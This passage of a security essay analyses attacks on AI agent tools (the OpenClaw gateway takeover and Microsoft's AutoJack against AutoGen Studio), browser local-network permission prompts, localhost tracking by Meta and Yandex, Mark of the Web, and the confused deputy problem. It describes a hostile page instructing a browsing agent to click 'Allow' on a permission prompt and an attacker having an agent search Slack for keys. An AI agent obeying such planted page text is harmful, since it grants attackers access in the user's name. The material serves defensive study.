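The gateway also paired local devices automatically, so the script could then register as a new device without Alice seeing a prompt.

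From there the attacker could do most of what Alice could. Luz lists commands for reading past conversations, sending messages to the agent, scheduling jobs, changing the rules about which actions need approval, and running commands on Alice's other connected devices, within any limits those devices set. The gateway hid passwords and keys when it displayed its configuration, but the attacker could instead ask the agent to look for keys in Alice's Slack messages.

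In its demonstration, Oasis Security used an unrelated website to guess the password, connect with full permissions and talk to the agent. It describes further steps, up to control of the whole workstation, but did not demonstrate them. They seem a fair inference given the list of commands. The company's headline claim that *any* website could take over an agent holds only for users with a guessable password, because 300 guesses a second would not have found a random token.

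Browsers offered uneven protection. According to Luz, Chrome and Edge's permission prompt for websites contacting local addresses did not yet cover WebSockets in February 2026, and Firefox covered them only for a minority of users. Safari blocked the connection if the hostile page was encrypted, under an older rule against mixing encrypted and unencrypted content.

Luz attributes the flaw to two meanings of a request's origin. Web developers mean the site whose script sent the request, while at the network level the origin is the machine that opened the connection. The gateway received both a hostile site's name in the header and a loopback address on the connection, but for most callers it used only the address.

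### AutoJack and the agent's own browser

In the OpenClaw attack, Alice had to visit the hostile page herself, but an agent that can browse may visit it for her. Microsoft described such an attack in June 2026 and named it AutoJack. It targeted AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft Research program that developers use to build and test agents.

AutoGen Studio had a WebSocket endpoint for connecting to MCP servers. Running programs was a reasonable thing for the endpoint to do, because an MCP host often starts its local servers itself. But it took the command from the request's URL, where it was stored in a simple encoding, and ran it without checking it against a list of permitted programs. A request could therefore start the Windows command shell as easily as a real MCP server.

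AutoGen Studio could require users to log in, through GitHub for example, but the component that enforced logins skipped all addresses under `/api/mcp`. Its programmers expected the WebSocket code to check each connection itself, but nobody had written that check. Turning on logins therefore protected the rest of the program but left this endpoint open to strangers.

The last flaw Microsoft describes involves the Origin header. The server was supposed to accept connections only from pages at `http://127.0.0.1` or `http://localhost`, but Microsoft argues that an agent on the same machine defeats this rule.

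Microsoft's researchers built a small demonstration agent that summarises web pages. They gave it the address of a hostile page, which it opened in a headless browser (one without a visible window). The page's script connected to AutoGen Studio, and within seconds the Windows calculator appeared on the desktop. Researchers traditionally use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might choose.

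The attack could succeed even if the language model worked as intended. The user asked for a summary of a page, the agent opened it, and the browser ran the page's script. An attacker might use prompt injection to steer an agent to the page, but a link in a comment on a news site could be enough. Microsoft points out that its filter for injected prompts might catch the injection but can't intercept the script.

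Few people were exposed. The stable version on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software, is 0.4.2.2, which has no MCP endpoint. The Hacker News (2026) found the vulnerable code in two pre-release versions it downloaded from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, although Microsoft states that the code was never in a release there. Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for them, so a plain installation was safe. Anyone who installed either pre-release had the flaw and, as of June, could not get a repaired version from PyPI. The repair was only in the source code on GitHub, where AutoGen's list of changes dates it to 11 March. Microsoft reported no attacks on real users.

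### Did the agent really defeat the Origin check?

Microsoft's explanation of the Origin flaw doesn't fit the WebSocket standard. Its post says that the check would stop a person's browser at evil.com but not a browser run by an agent, because "anything it loads inherits the localhost identity." That is true of the network address, which is loopback for both browsers. But in the standard, Fette and Melnikov define the Origin header as the origin of the code that opens the connection, so a script downloaded from www.example.com sends `http://www.example.com` wherever the browser is running. The post gives the hostile page's address as `http://attacker.example/websocket-interactive`. A headless browser showing that page should send `http://attacker.example`, and a working check should refuse it.

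| What opens the connection | Origin header | Would a localhost-only check accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's browser, on a page from attacker.example | `http://attacker.example` | No |
| The agent's browser, on the same page | `http://attacker.example` | No |
| Either browser, on a page served from localhost | `http://localhost`, plus any unusual port | Yes, if the check ignores the port |
| A program that isn't a browser | Whatever the program puts there | Yes, if it puts in a local address |

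The calculator did open, though, most likely because nothing checked the Origin header on this endpoint. The code Microsoft prints for it, which is abridged, reads the command and starts the session without checking the header. Microsoft also classifies the flaw under the standard category "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", which doesn't fit a check that was present but fooled. The list of local addresses may have applied only to ordinary web requests. If so, AutoJack didn't need an agent, because a hostile page in the developer's everyday browser could also have started the calculator, just as one could log in to OpenClaw.

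The demonstration's setup could also be the reason, since Microsoft ran it on a single workstation. If the researchers served the hostile page from that machine under a local address, the browser would have sent a local origin, and a check that ignored port numbers would have accepted it. The same check would reject an attacker's page served from the internet, even with DNS rebinding, because the page's origin would still contain the attacker's domain name.

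The explanation does work for tools that aren't browsers. Microsoft's list of risky tools includes ones that run code, and code that opens a WebSocket directly can set the Origin header to any value, as Fette and Melnikov warn. But the attacker would have to get the agent to run his code, which takes more than showing it a page. If he managed that, and nothing confined the code, he could start the calculator without AutoGen Studio, which makes this another case of Raymond Chen's airtight hatchway.

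Microsoft's advice that Origin checks alone are the wrong control for an agent is right about programs that write their own headers but misleading about browsers. A developer who followed it might drop a check that would have stopped the demonstrated attack, if the page really came from attacker.example. Alice might never visit attacker.example herself, but an agent that follows links on her behalf can open it while she is doing something else.

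### Repairing the two services

AutoGen's maintainers fixed AutoJack by requiring the caller to first send the command in a separate request. The server stores the command under a random one-time ID. The WebSocket connection can then supply only an ID, and the server refuses any it doesn't recognise. Both steps now go through the normal login check, and the fix doesn't rely on the Origin header.

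The ID appears to act as a request token. Even if a hostile page sent the first request, the browser would withhold the reply, so the page would have no ID for the second. As with Transmission, this protection works only if the page can't read replies. Rebinding would let a page read the ID, so a user who runs AutoGen Studio with logins turned off would still want it to check the Host header. Microsoft also advises developers to list the programs that an endpoint may start and to run the browsing agent under a different account from their own.

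OpenClaw could have rejected the page's connection by checking the Origin header, which a browser must send when it opens a WebSocket and which a page's script cannot remove or change. A caller that claims to be a command-line tool but sends `https://malicious.example.com` in that header is a web page. If the gateway had refused every unfamiliar origin, regardless of what the caller claimed to be, the script would never have reached the password check. Command-line tools, which send no Origin header, could still have connected, and the password and the limit on guesses would have protected the gateway from other local programs.

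The Origin check works because the browser records which site each script came from and puts that site's name in a request header the script can't alter. An agent's own tool calls carry no such label, so if the agent reads a page on attacker.com and then calls a local service, the service receives a request with no header naming attacker.com.

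## Browser disputes over local addresses and local files

A page from attacker.com can reach Alice's notes server only because her browser lets public websites connect to loopback addresses. For most of the web's history, the major browsers allowed this without asking the user, and browser makers argued for years about whether to stop. They had argued even earlier about locally saved web pages, which early browsers trusted far more than pages on the internet. Both disputes were about how much a browser should infer from something being local.

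### Why websites contact local programs

Some websites have good reasons to contact a visitor's devices. WICG, a group in which browser makers develop new web features, gives several examples in its draft standard *Local Network Access*. A printer company's support page reads the printer's diagnostics and shows a visitor which part has failed. An employer's login page contacts `http://localhost:45678`, where an authentication app checks the employee's device. The website of Plex, a media program, plays films directly from a server in the user's home. Van Ieperen's master's thesis, *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), adds eduVPN, whose users log in on a website that then passes the result to the program on their machine.

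When browsers block direct requests to localhost, developers may turn to less secure workarounds. Safari blocked encrypted pages from making unencrypted requests to localhost, and in 2017 developers asked the WebKit project to make an exception. One of them explained that desktop programs were getting around the rule by including an HTTPS certificate and its private key in the software. He had heard that other programs installed their own root certificate, which can be used to authenticate any website. If the private key for a root certificate leaked, an attacker could impersonate a user's bank.

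Opponents of an exception argued that it would expose every service on loopback to every web page. In a 2018 thread about blocking loopback access completely, the WebKit engineer Alexey Proskuryakov acknowledged that developers had come to rely on that access, but wrote that "user security and privacy is the primary consideration by far."

Besides forged requests, another concern was fingerprinting, in which a site recognises a visitor by details of their computer, such as which local programs and devices respond. In *Localhost Resource Permission*, a post from the browser company Brave, Snyder reported that many popular sites probed local networks, often for this purpose. Brave added a permission for localhost before Chrome did.

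Some websites probe local addresses to detect fraud. Van Ieperen reviews a survey that found 116 of the 100,000 most popular sites making local requests in 2020. Seven of the ten most popular domains that contacted localhost belonged to eBay, which was looking for remote-control software as a sign of fraud. This check may well be in Alice's interest, but she had no way of knowing it was happening.

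### How Meta and Yandex used localhost

In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex had been using loopback to identify people on the web. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two companies connected web browsing to apps on Android phones. Both make popular apps, and both provide scripts that millions of websites use to measure visits and advertising.

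1. Alice opens the Facebook or Instagram app and then switches to her browser. The app keeps running in the background and listens on a loopback port.
2. She visits a shop whose page includes Meta's script, the Meta Pixel. The script stores a cookie containing an ID for her browser on that site, and reports the visit to Meta under that ID.
3. The script also sends the ID to 127.0.0.1. It hides the ID in the opening message of a WebRTC connection, a browser feature designed for video calls.
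4. The app, in which Alice is logged in, receives the ID and forwards it to Meta.

Meta could now match the visit to Alice's account. Clearing her cookies, browsing in private mode or using a VPN would not have prevented this.

Yandex sent the data in the opposite direction, from the app to the web page. Its script contacted a Yandex app on the phone, and the app replied with the phone's advertising ID and other device identifiers, which the script passed on to Yandex. The company had done this since February 2017. Its apps waited about three days before they started listening, so researchers who tested an app for a few minutes or hours would have missed it. Yandex also shipped a certificate and its private key inside its apps, which was the workaround that the WebKit developers had complained about.

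Vlummens and colleagues visited 100,000 popular sites with a crawler that imitated an Android phone. In April 2025, 17,368 of them opened WebRTC connections to localhost when visited from the United States, and Meta accounted for 99.2% of these. In a separate crawl that did not interact with cookie banners, Meta's script still contacted localhost on about three-quarters of the affected sites. Both companies stopped on 3 June, the day the researchers made their findings public. A crawl later that month found 437 sites still using such connections.

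The Host and Origin checks could not have protected Alice. They let a service reject pages that its developer didn't expect, but Meta wrote both the script and the app, so the service on her phone was built to communicate with the script.

### From the server's consent to the user's

Chrome's first plan for restricting local requests relied on the local service. Under Chrome's *Private Network Access*, a website had to obtain permission from a server on a private network before sending it a request. The browser would first send a short preliminary request, or preflight, with this header:

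`Access-Control-Request-Private-Network: true`

The server could agree by replying with another:

`Access-Control-Allow-Private-Network: true`

Without that reply, the browser would not send the real request. This would have worked well against forgery. Alice's notes server would not have sent the second header, because its developer had never heard of the scheme, so the browser would have dropped the command to delete her notes.

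But an old printer wouldn't have sent the header either. If its maker no longer updated its software, the printer could never send it, even if Alice wanted the support page to reach the printer. Chrome planned to enforce the preflights from version 130, but compatibility problems stopped the rollout, according to Chrome's *Private Network Access on hold*. In March 2025, the Chrome engineer Chris Thompson proposed in *Intent to Prototype* that Chrome instead ask the user for permission before a website could contact the local network.

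The disclosure about Meta and Yandex came three months later and gave browser makers another reason to prefer the new approach. As van Ieperen points out, an app cooperating with a website can send the header that grants permission. Requiring the server's consent can protect the server from attack, but it doesn't protect a user whom the server is helping to track.

### What Local Network Access checks

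The draft of Local Network Access, the replacement, sorts addresses into three groups, from least to most public: loopback, local (other devices on the same network) and public (everything else). A request needs permission if its destination is less public than the address the page came from.

In simplified form, the browser handles a request from a public page to Alice's notes server like this:

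1. It connects to the server and notes the numeric address, 127.0.0.1.
2. It compares this with the address that supplied the page. The page came from a public address, so the request needs permission.
3. If the page arrived over an unencrypted connection, the browser refuses the request without asking Alice.
4. Otherwise, it applies any choice she has already made for that site, or shows her a prompt.

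Because the check uses the numeric address, it also works against DNS rebinding. In the rebinding attack on Alice's notes, the browser would detect a page from a public address contacting 127.0.0.1. It would refuse the request at the third step because the page was unencrypted. An encrypted page would face a different obstacle, since the notes server has no valid certificate for attacker.com.

Forged requests are harder to stop completely. According to the WICG draft, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, checks navigation inside a frame but not navigation of the whole tab. The hidden form that deleted Alice's notes could therefore still work if it loaded the server's reply in the main window. She would see the page change only after the notes were gone. Chromium also doesn't yet cover attacks from inside the local network, according to the draft. For example, a hotel's wifi login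 page might probe services on a guest's laptop.

A page served from loopback needs no permission. The draft's rationale is that software on the user's device already has "the most privileged vantage point on the user's network". Browser vendors make the same argument about malware, and it is fair for programs. It is weaker for a page served by a local program, because the page may contain text or scripts that somebody else wrote.

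WICG presents the prompt as an addition to the service's own defences. For instance, it tells router makers that they must still protect their administration pages against forged requests.

### Where the browsers stand

| Browser | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 138 | Users could turn on the prompt for testing |
| Chrome | 142 | Prompt on by default for ordinary web requests |
| Chrome | 145 | Separate permissions for loopback and for the local network |
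| Chrome | 147 | Prompt extended to WebSockets |
| Firefox | 147 | Gradual start for users of strict tracking protection |
| Firefox | 153 | Prompt on by default for all desktop users |
| Firefox | 154 (beta) | Prompt extended to WebSockets |

Chrome (2025) invited developers to test the prompt in June 2025 and released version 142 on 28 October. At first, a single permission covered both Alice's printer and the programs on her laptop. Chao (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, split it in two, so Alice could let a site reach one without the other.

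Chrome's prompt took longer to cover WebSockets. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* attributes the delay, from version 144 to 147, to the holidays and concerns among business customers. The change affected few sites. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), roughly 0.1% of page loads involved a WebSocket connection to a local address, and fraud checks probably inflated that figure. Because of the delay, the prompt didn't cover ClawJacked, the attack on OpenClaw.

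Mozilla turned on the restrictions for all desktop users in Firefox 153, released on 21 July 2026, and left Android for later releases, according to its *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) and *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). The beta of Firefox 154, first offered on 22 July, extended the prompt to WebSockets (Mozilla, 2026).

Safari was further behind, and WebKit's engineers were still building the check in July 2026. In *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, Gower (2026) noted that Safari had no prompt yet, so the test version refused any request that would need one. In a related change, *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses*, Gower (2026) wrote that WebKit needed to treat loopback more permissively than the rest of the local network. Gower gave no reason there, although loopback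 is the address that most needs protection when an agent's services run on a laptop.

### Can anyone answer the prompt?

Before Chrome shipped the prompt, reviewers at the World Wide Web Consortium's Technical Architecture Group questioned whether people could answer it sensibly. Consent should be freely given, specific and informed, and most reviewers thought the prompt failed on all three counts. Few users know what a local network is, the permission covers a lot, and refusing it may break the site. But some members thought a well-written prompt could obtain meaningful consent.

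In reply, Thompson (2025) agreed that a prompt was "somewhat non-ideal" but argued that any speed bump was better than the existing situation. He expected the prompt to discourage secret tracking by making it visible. Meta's behaviour gives this argument some support. Its script had moved from ordinary web requests, which appear in Chrome's standard developer tools, to WebRTC, which doesn't. A company that chose the less visible method would presumably not want a prompt to appear on millions of phones.

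People who keep seeing unexplained prompts unrelated to what they are doing may also learn to click "Allow". Van Ieperen visited 45,000 websites and found that most local requests came from bot detection, developer mistakes or attempts to reach a program that belonged to the site.

A website and an app that work together can sometimes avoid the prompt. Van Ieperen found a way to do this with encrypted connections, in which the browser sends the site's name before encryption begins. Suppose every name ending in `.tracker.example` leads to 127.0.0.1. A script requests `https://alice123.tracker.example`, and an app on the phone reads "alice123" from the browser's opening message. The connection fails, but the app already has the ID. Van Ieperen recommends showing the prompt before the browser connects. The trick is much less useful for attacking a service that isn't cooperating with the website,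 because Alice's notes server would not treat the name of a failed connection as a command.

### When an agent drives the browser

The WICG draft doesn't mention AI agents, and neither do Chrome's and Mozilla's announcements of the prompt. All of them assume that a person is looking at the screen. The draft promises only that "the user consents to access from the public internet", which offers little protection if a program answers the prompt for the user.

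Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise a page on attacker.example, and the page tries to open a WebSocket to a service on her laptop. If the agent can click on anything on the screen, it can click "Allow" on the browser's permission prompt. The attacker might include text on the page instructing it to do so, claiming that the article won't load otherwise. If the agent follows this instruction, the attacker has in effect approved the request in Alice's name.

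Passing the prompt to Alice is safer but not very informative. She didn't choose to visit attacker.example and may not know why her agent is there. When she uses the browser herself, she can at least compare the request with what she was trying to do. In the draft's example, she is reading a technical support forum and rejects a request from a site she doesn't recognise.

A headless browser has no window for showing a prompt, so the developer has to choose the answer in advance. Browser automation tools can grant permissions from code, and a developer who wants to avoid interruptions may grant too many. According to Chromium's notice about extending the experiment, WebView, the built-in component that Android apps use to display web pages, grants the permission automatically because apps have no way to grant new types of permission through it. This check would therefore not protect an agent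 built on WebView.

The permission is still useful to an agent's developer when it can be decided without a prompt. WebKit's test version denies the request whenever it would need to prompt, which is a sensible default for a browser that an agent controls. Chrome lets administrators use company policies to block sites from making local requests or to allow particular sites. A developer could block all public sites and make an exception for the employer's login page. But the permission doesn't apply if the agent fetches a page with a command-line tool or calls a local service directly, because those requests don't go through the browser.

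### Is a downloaded page local?

The attacker could also email his page to Alice as an attachment. If she saves it and opens it in her browser, its address begins with `file:` instead of `http:`. WICG's editors were unsure how to classify such pages, but for now they treat them as local because they consider a file as much a part of the user's system as anything on a loopback address. Under that rule, the page could contact Alice's notes server without a prompt. An Origin check on the server would still help, since a page opened from disk does not have localhost as its origin.

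Microsoft had already learned that this reasoning could be risky. Internet Explorer sorted pages into security zones, with different rules for the internet, the company network and the user's own computer. Files on the disk belonged to the Local Machine Zone, which had hardly any restrictions. Scripts in that zone could use ActiveX controls, Windows components that in some cases could read files or start programs. Allowing this made sense if Alice had put the file there herself and knew what it contained.

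Attackers looked for ways to get their scripts into that zone, such as tricking the browser into saving a page in a predictable place and then opening it, or inserting a script into a page that came with Windows. In June 2004, in an attack Microsoft called Download.Ject, criminals broke into legitimate web servers and added code that exploited flaws of this kind to install keystroke-recording software on visitors' computers.

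Two months later, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2 with a change called Local Machine Zone Lockdown. Internet Explorer now blocked scripts and ActiveX controls in pages opened from the disk unless the user allowed them. In this respect, a file on Alice's computer had fewer privileges than a page on the internet, which could normally run scripts.

The lockdown caused trouble for developers whose software came with HTML manuals. Microsoft's solution was to let them add a comment to the page:

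`<!-- saved from url=(0014)about:internet -->`

Internet Explorer applied the rules for internet pages to any file containing a comment that Microsoft called the Mark of the Web. Scripts in the file could run, but without the powers of the old local zone. When a user saved a page from the web, the browser added a version of this comment containing the page's original address.

Browsers also had to decide whether a page opened from a local file could read other files. The same-origin policy was little help, because file addresses normally have no host name or port to tell them apart. If a browser treated all files as one origin, a downloaded page could read every file Alice could. From 2008, Firefox limited a page to files in its own folder and the folders inside it. But people keep most downloads in one folder, so a hostile page could still read a bank statement saved there.

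In July 2019, Firefox 68 made every file a separate origin, as Chrome already did. Mozilla's security advisory, CVE-2019-11730, describes an attack that Luigi Gubello demonstrated. A popular Android messaging app saved attachments under predictable names, so a malicious HTML attachment, once opened in Firefox, could read attachments sent by other people and upload them to a server.

Mozilla has since tightened the rules for browser extensions too. Before Firefox 153, an extension with access to all websites could also read local files. Users now have to grant file access separately (Mozilla, *Eyedropper Quick Action, geckodriver 0.37, and Tighter File Permissions*, 2026).

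### Labels that travel with a file

A comment can mark an HTML page but not a program or a spreadsheet. Service Pack 2 therefore also introduced a label for files of any type. When Alice downloads a file, her browser or mail program attaches a small hidden record to it, which might look like this:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
HostUrl=https://attacker.com/invoice.docm
```

The number 3 stands for the internet zone. Newer versions of Windows can also record the address, as in the last line. People now also call this record the Mark of the Web. It normally stays with the file when Alice moves the file to another folder on the disk, so Windows can warn her before she runs a program she downloaded months ago.

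Apple added something similar to Mac OS X in 2007. A browser attaches a quarantine label to each download, recording which program saved it and when. The first time the user opens a quarantined app, macOS asks for confirmation. Later versions of macOS also check who signed the app.

Microsoft Office uses the Mark of the Web to decide whether to run macros, small programs stored inside documents. For years, Word and Excel blocked macros by default but showed a button to enable them, so attackers wrote documents that told readers to click it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button from the warning. It began the change in April, withdrew it in July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month.

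A user can still unblock a file through its properties window, and companies can exempt publishers or folders they trust. Without such an exception, two identical spreadsheets in the same folder can now behave differently because one came from the internet and the other from a colleague's shared drive. Like the browsers, Windows and macOS have largely stopped treating a file's presence on the disk as evidence that the user trusts its contents, and look instead at where the file came from.

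### How files lose their labels

Attackers responded to the macro block by finding files that would arrive without a label. In July 2022, the security company Proofpoint reported that the use of macros in the email campaigns it tracked had fallen by about 66% since the previous October, while the use of Windows shortcuts and container files, such as disk images and archives, had risen by nearly 175%. Disk images were useful to attackers because Windows labeled the image but not the files inside. Microsoft changed this in November 2022.

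Archive programs caused similar trouble. In 2022, 7-Zip, a popular free one, added an option to copy the Mark of the Web to extracted files, but the option was off by default. Even with it on, 7-Zip didn't properly copy the mark to files from an archive inside another archive. Trend Micro's Peter Girnus found criminals exploiting this flaw, CVE-2025-0411, against organisations in Ukraine.

1. The victim received an archive by email, and Windows marked it as coming from the internet.
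2. The victim opened it in 7-Zip and found a second archive inside.
3. The victim opened a file in the second archive, which looked like a document but was really a script or a shortcut.
4. 7-Zip extracted the file without copying the mark, so Windows ran it without the usual warning.

The attackers used this method to install malware called SmokeLoader. 7-Zip's developer fixed the flaw in version 24.09, released in November 2024.

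Labels can also be missing without any attack. Memory sticks often use a file system that can't store the Windows label, so a file copied to one loses it. Command-line download tools such as curl normally don't add a label, and an agent that works in a terminal may fetch many of its files that way.

These gaps matter because Windows treats an unmarked file as local. It can't distinguish a spreadsheet that Alice made from one that lost its mark when extracted from an archive. Treating every unmarked file as suspicious would be safer, but Alice would then get warnings about her own work and soon learn to ignore the warnings.

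Even a label that is never lost applies only to the file itself. If Alice's agent reads a marked document and saves a summary, Windows doesn't mark the summary, because a local program wrote it. Any instruction the agent copied from the original now looks like it came from Alice's computer.

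## The confused deputy and ambient authority

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for someone who lacks them. Alice's browser becomes a confused deputy when it delivers a forged request from attacker.com to her notes server, which attacker.com can't reach directly. The name comes from a 1988 article by operating-system designer Norm Hardy about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records even though its code contained no mistake.

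### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, about eleven years before the paper was published. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and the compiler wrote to two files.

One was a statistics file, STAT, also in SYSX, where the compiler recorded which features of the programming language people used. The compiler's code contained this file's name. Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to STAT, and this license let it write to any file in SYSX. The other file was for optional debugging output, and the user chose its name.

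SYSX also contained Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL.

1. A user ran the compiler and gave BILL, in SYSX, as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

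Hardy couldn't find a line of code to blame. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to the SYSX directory, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were allowed to write there. A check for BILL would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

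The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the license, which made the code wrong without changing a line of it. Raymond Chen's litware.exe, by contrast, treated part of a file name as a command, a bug that a pair of quotation marks could fix.

### Two sources of authority

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the permissions of the user who ran it and Tymshare's permissions, which came with the license. The compiler was supposed to use the license to write statistics and the user's permissions to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use.

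Let *U* be the set of files the user may write to and *L* the set the license covers. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to a file *f* whenever

*f* ∈ *U* ∪ *L*

Tymshare needed a rule that required *f* ∈ *L* for statistics and *f* ∈ *U* for debugging output. The user chose BILL for debugging output. BILL was in *L* but not in *U*, so that rule would have rejected it, but the rule in force allowed it.

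Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler chose the user's authority to write debugging output, a request to open BILL would fail. This was enough for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The system also had permissions for things other than files, and extending the repair to them meant changing code in many places. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

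### Capabilities and ambient authority

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each user would supply another for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first for statistics and the second for debugging output. It would never handle a file name, and a user without access to BILL would have no capability for BILL to give the compiler.

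Unix file descriptors come close to this. When a program opens a file, it gets a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, which it can pass to another program. If Alice's shell opens an output file with her permissions and passes the descriptor to a compiler, the compiler can write to that file without knowing its name.

Most software instead relies on what Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority, "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user." On Unix, for example, a program opens a file by supplying its name, and the operating system checks whether the program's account may use that file. The paper compares this to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. The program can use a permission without choosing it or specifying what the access is for.

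Cookies are ambient in this sense because the browser attaches them no matter who chose the address. A loopback connection to a service without a password is also ambient. Every request from Alice's machine carries the same permission, including requests created by a stranger's web page.

### Impersonation, malware and privilege escalation

Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, defines the term in a mailing-list thread, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This is a little too broad, since a public web server does that whenever a stranger requests a page, and the harm comes when whoever designates the resource has no right to it.

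Karp finds that people often mistake other problems for the confused deputy. If Bob steals Alice's password and logs in as her, that is impersonation, and the service is wrong about who is calling. Tymshare's operating system, by contrast, correctly identified its caller as the compiler. If Alice installs a game that secretly copies her tax returns, that is malware, and the program is doing what its author intended. Hardy called such Trojan horses the "companion problem", since they abuse the permissions a user gives to any program she runs.

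Privilege escalation, Raymond Chen's test for a security hole, is a broader term than "confused deputy". For example, Bob might exploit a memory bug in a system service to run his own code as an administrator, and could then do whatever he liked. The Tymshare user gained much less, because he never held the compiler's license and only chose one file for the compiler to use it on.

### Tyler Close's argument against access lists

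An access control list, or ACL, records who may use a resource and how. In *ACLs don't*, Tyler Close argued that ACLs can't make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because messages between them don't retain the information that the decision requires. The 2009 Oakland security conference rejected the paper, which also appeared as an HP Labs technical report. Applied to Hardy's compiler, the argument goes like this:

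1. An ACL decides on the basis of who sends a request, which resource it names and what it would do.
2. A deputy sends some requests for its own purposes and others in which somebody else has chosen the resource.
3. The request doesn't record who made that choice.
4. The correct decision can depend on it. The compiler should be able to write statistics to STAT, but not debugging output that a user has directed there.
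5. In both cases the ACL sees the compiler asking to write to STAT, so it gives the same answer, and one of the answers is wrong.

Tymshare could have protected the billing records with an ordinary access list that let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX. But no access list can protect STAT from a program whose job is to write to it, so the example has to be STAT. Hardy left it to his readers to show that access lists don't solve the problem, and reminded them that STAT needs protection too. Miller, one of Close's main allies, summed up the flaw as delaying the access check until after "the crucial information has been lost."

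Close (2009) gave a web version with three sites, one that manages photos, one that prints them and one that stores files for both.

1. A page from the photo site asks the printing site to start a job. The printing site creates an empty file at `storage.example.org/job123`, lets the photo site write to it and returns the address.
2. The page asks the storage site to copy `photo123` to that address.
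3. The storage site sees from the Origin header that the request came from the photo site, which may write there, and makes the copy.

Now suppose the printing site dishonestly returns the address of `photo456`, another of the user's pictures. The photo site asks the storage site for the copy as before. Because the photo site is allowed to change its own photos, the storage site overwrites `photo456`. The photo site corresponds to the compiler, and the printing site to the user who typed BILL.

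One reply is that the photo site should check the address. In *Implementor interest in a W3C WebApps proposal* (Barth, 2010), a thread among Chrome's developers, Dirk Pranke pointed out that the site could require the address to begin with `/job`, and that specific applications do this all the time. Close's counterexample was the Atom Publishing Protocol, in which a server chooses the addresses of new items, so a general-purpose client has no pattern to check them against.

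Another reply is to dispute the third premise, since designers can design requests to show whose choice they carry. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple proposed a rule called "Don't Be A Deputy", under which a site should either never make requests on behalf of another site or make them look different from its own. For example, the storage site could have a separate copy-to-printer command that accepts only print jobs as destinations. Close thought the first option ruled out most communication between sites and said he didn't understand how the second would work.

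The second option can work if both sides agree on the format. But it is a version of switching hats, and the storage site no longer decides by sender and resource alone. Close's argument therefore holds against plain access lists but doesn't rule out a system that adds the missing information.

### The fight over cross-origin requests

Close and Miller were trying to change Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), the web standard that lets a server allow pages from other sites to read its replies. Under CORS, the browser sends an Origin header naming the requesting site and can attach the user's cookies. In an exchange with van Kesteren (2009), who edited the standard, Miller complained that this "merely postpones" the confused deputy problem by one level. In the printing example, the header names the photo site even though the printing site chose the address.

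Despite this complaint, checking the Origin header on Alice's notes server is still worthwhile because it stops requests sent by attacker.com's own pages. The check fails if the server also accepts requests from an honest site that lets strangers choose where its requests go.

Close and Miller first published their alternative as *Uniform Messaging, a CSRF resistant profile of CORS* (2009). In a fuller draft, *Uniform Messaging Policy, Level One* (2010), they specified that browsers should leave cookies, login details and the page's origin out of requests, even when a page contacts its own site. A server would protect a resource by checking for a secret token in the address or body of the request, and each token would apply to one resource. They warned against broader permissions such as "apply delete permission to any identifier in this request", because an attacker may supply the identifier.

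Under this policy, the printing site would return an address containing a token for `job123`. To have `photo456` overwritten, it would have to supply the token for that photo, which it doesn't have.

Close (2010) showed that the same weakness could leak data. He imagined a page on My Yahoo that gets the address of the day's most active investment from an outside site, fetches the price and posts it to the user's public activity stream. An attacker then gets the outside site to return the address of the user's private portfolio. Because the request comes from My Yahoo, Yahoo's finance server sends the portfolio, and the page publishes it. The page's author has no way to know that this address, unlike the others, comes with a hidden permission.

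Several browser engineers were unconvinced. Hickson (2010) argued that CORS was no more to blame for sites that misused it than HTML is for sites that display a stranger's text without checking it. He also feared that sites would find it easier to ask users for their passwords than to pass tokens. Stachowiak (2010) objected that secrets in web pages and addresses are hard to keep. He preferred adding a token to CORS, since an attacker would then need both a confused deputy and a stolen token.

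CORS won mostly because browsers already had it. By April 2010, Safari, Chrome and Firefox supported it, and Internet Explorer had a limited version. Adam Barth, who had helped design the Origin header, told the Chrome developers that Uniform Messaging might lead to more secure applications, but that browser makers didn't want to remove a feature they had shipped. When asked whether anyone had seen such attacks on CORS, Miller answered that the first reported exploit of the original forgery hole came around five years after browsers created it.

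Hill (2011), who co-chaired the group then responsible for CORS, gave the best argument for adopting it. He argued that attackers could already do these things with ordinary web forms, so CORS gave them no fundamentally new power. He considered ambient authority a larger question about the web that shouldn't hold up one standard. These were reasonable grounds, but they didn't answer Close's argument.

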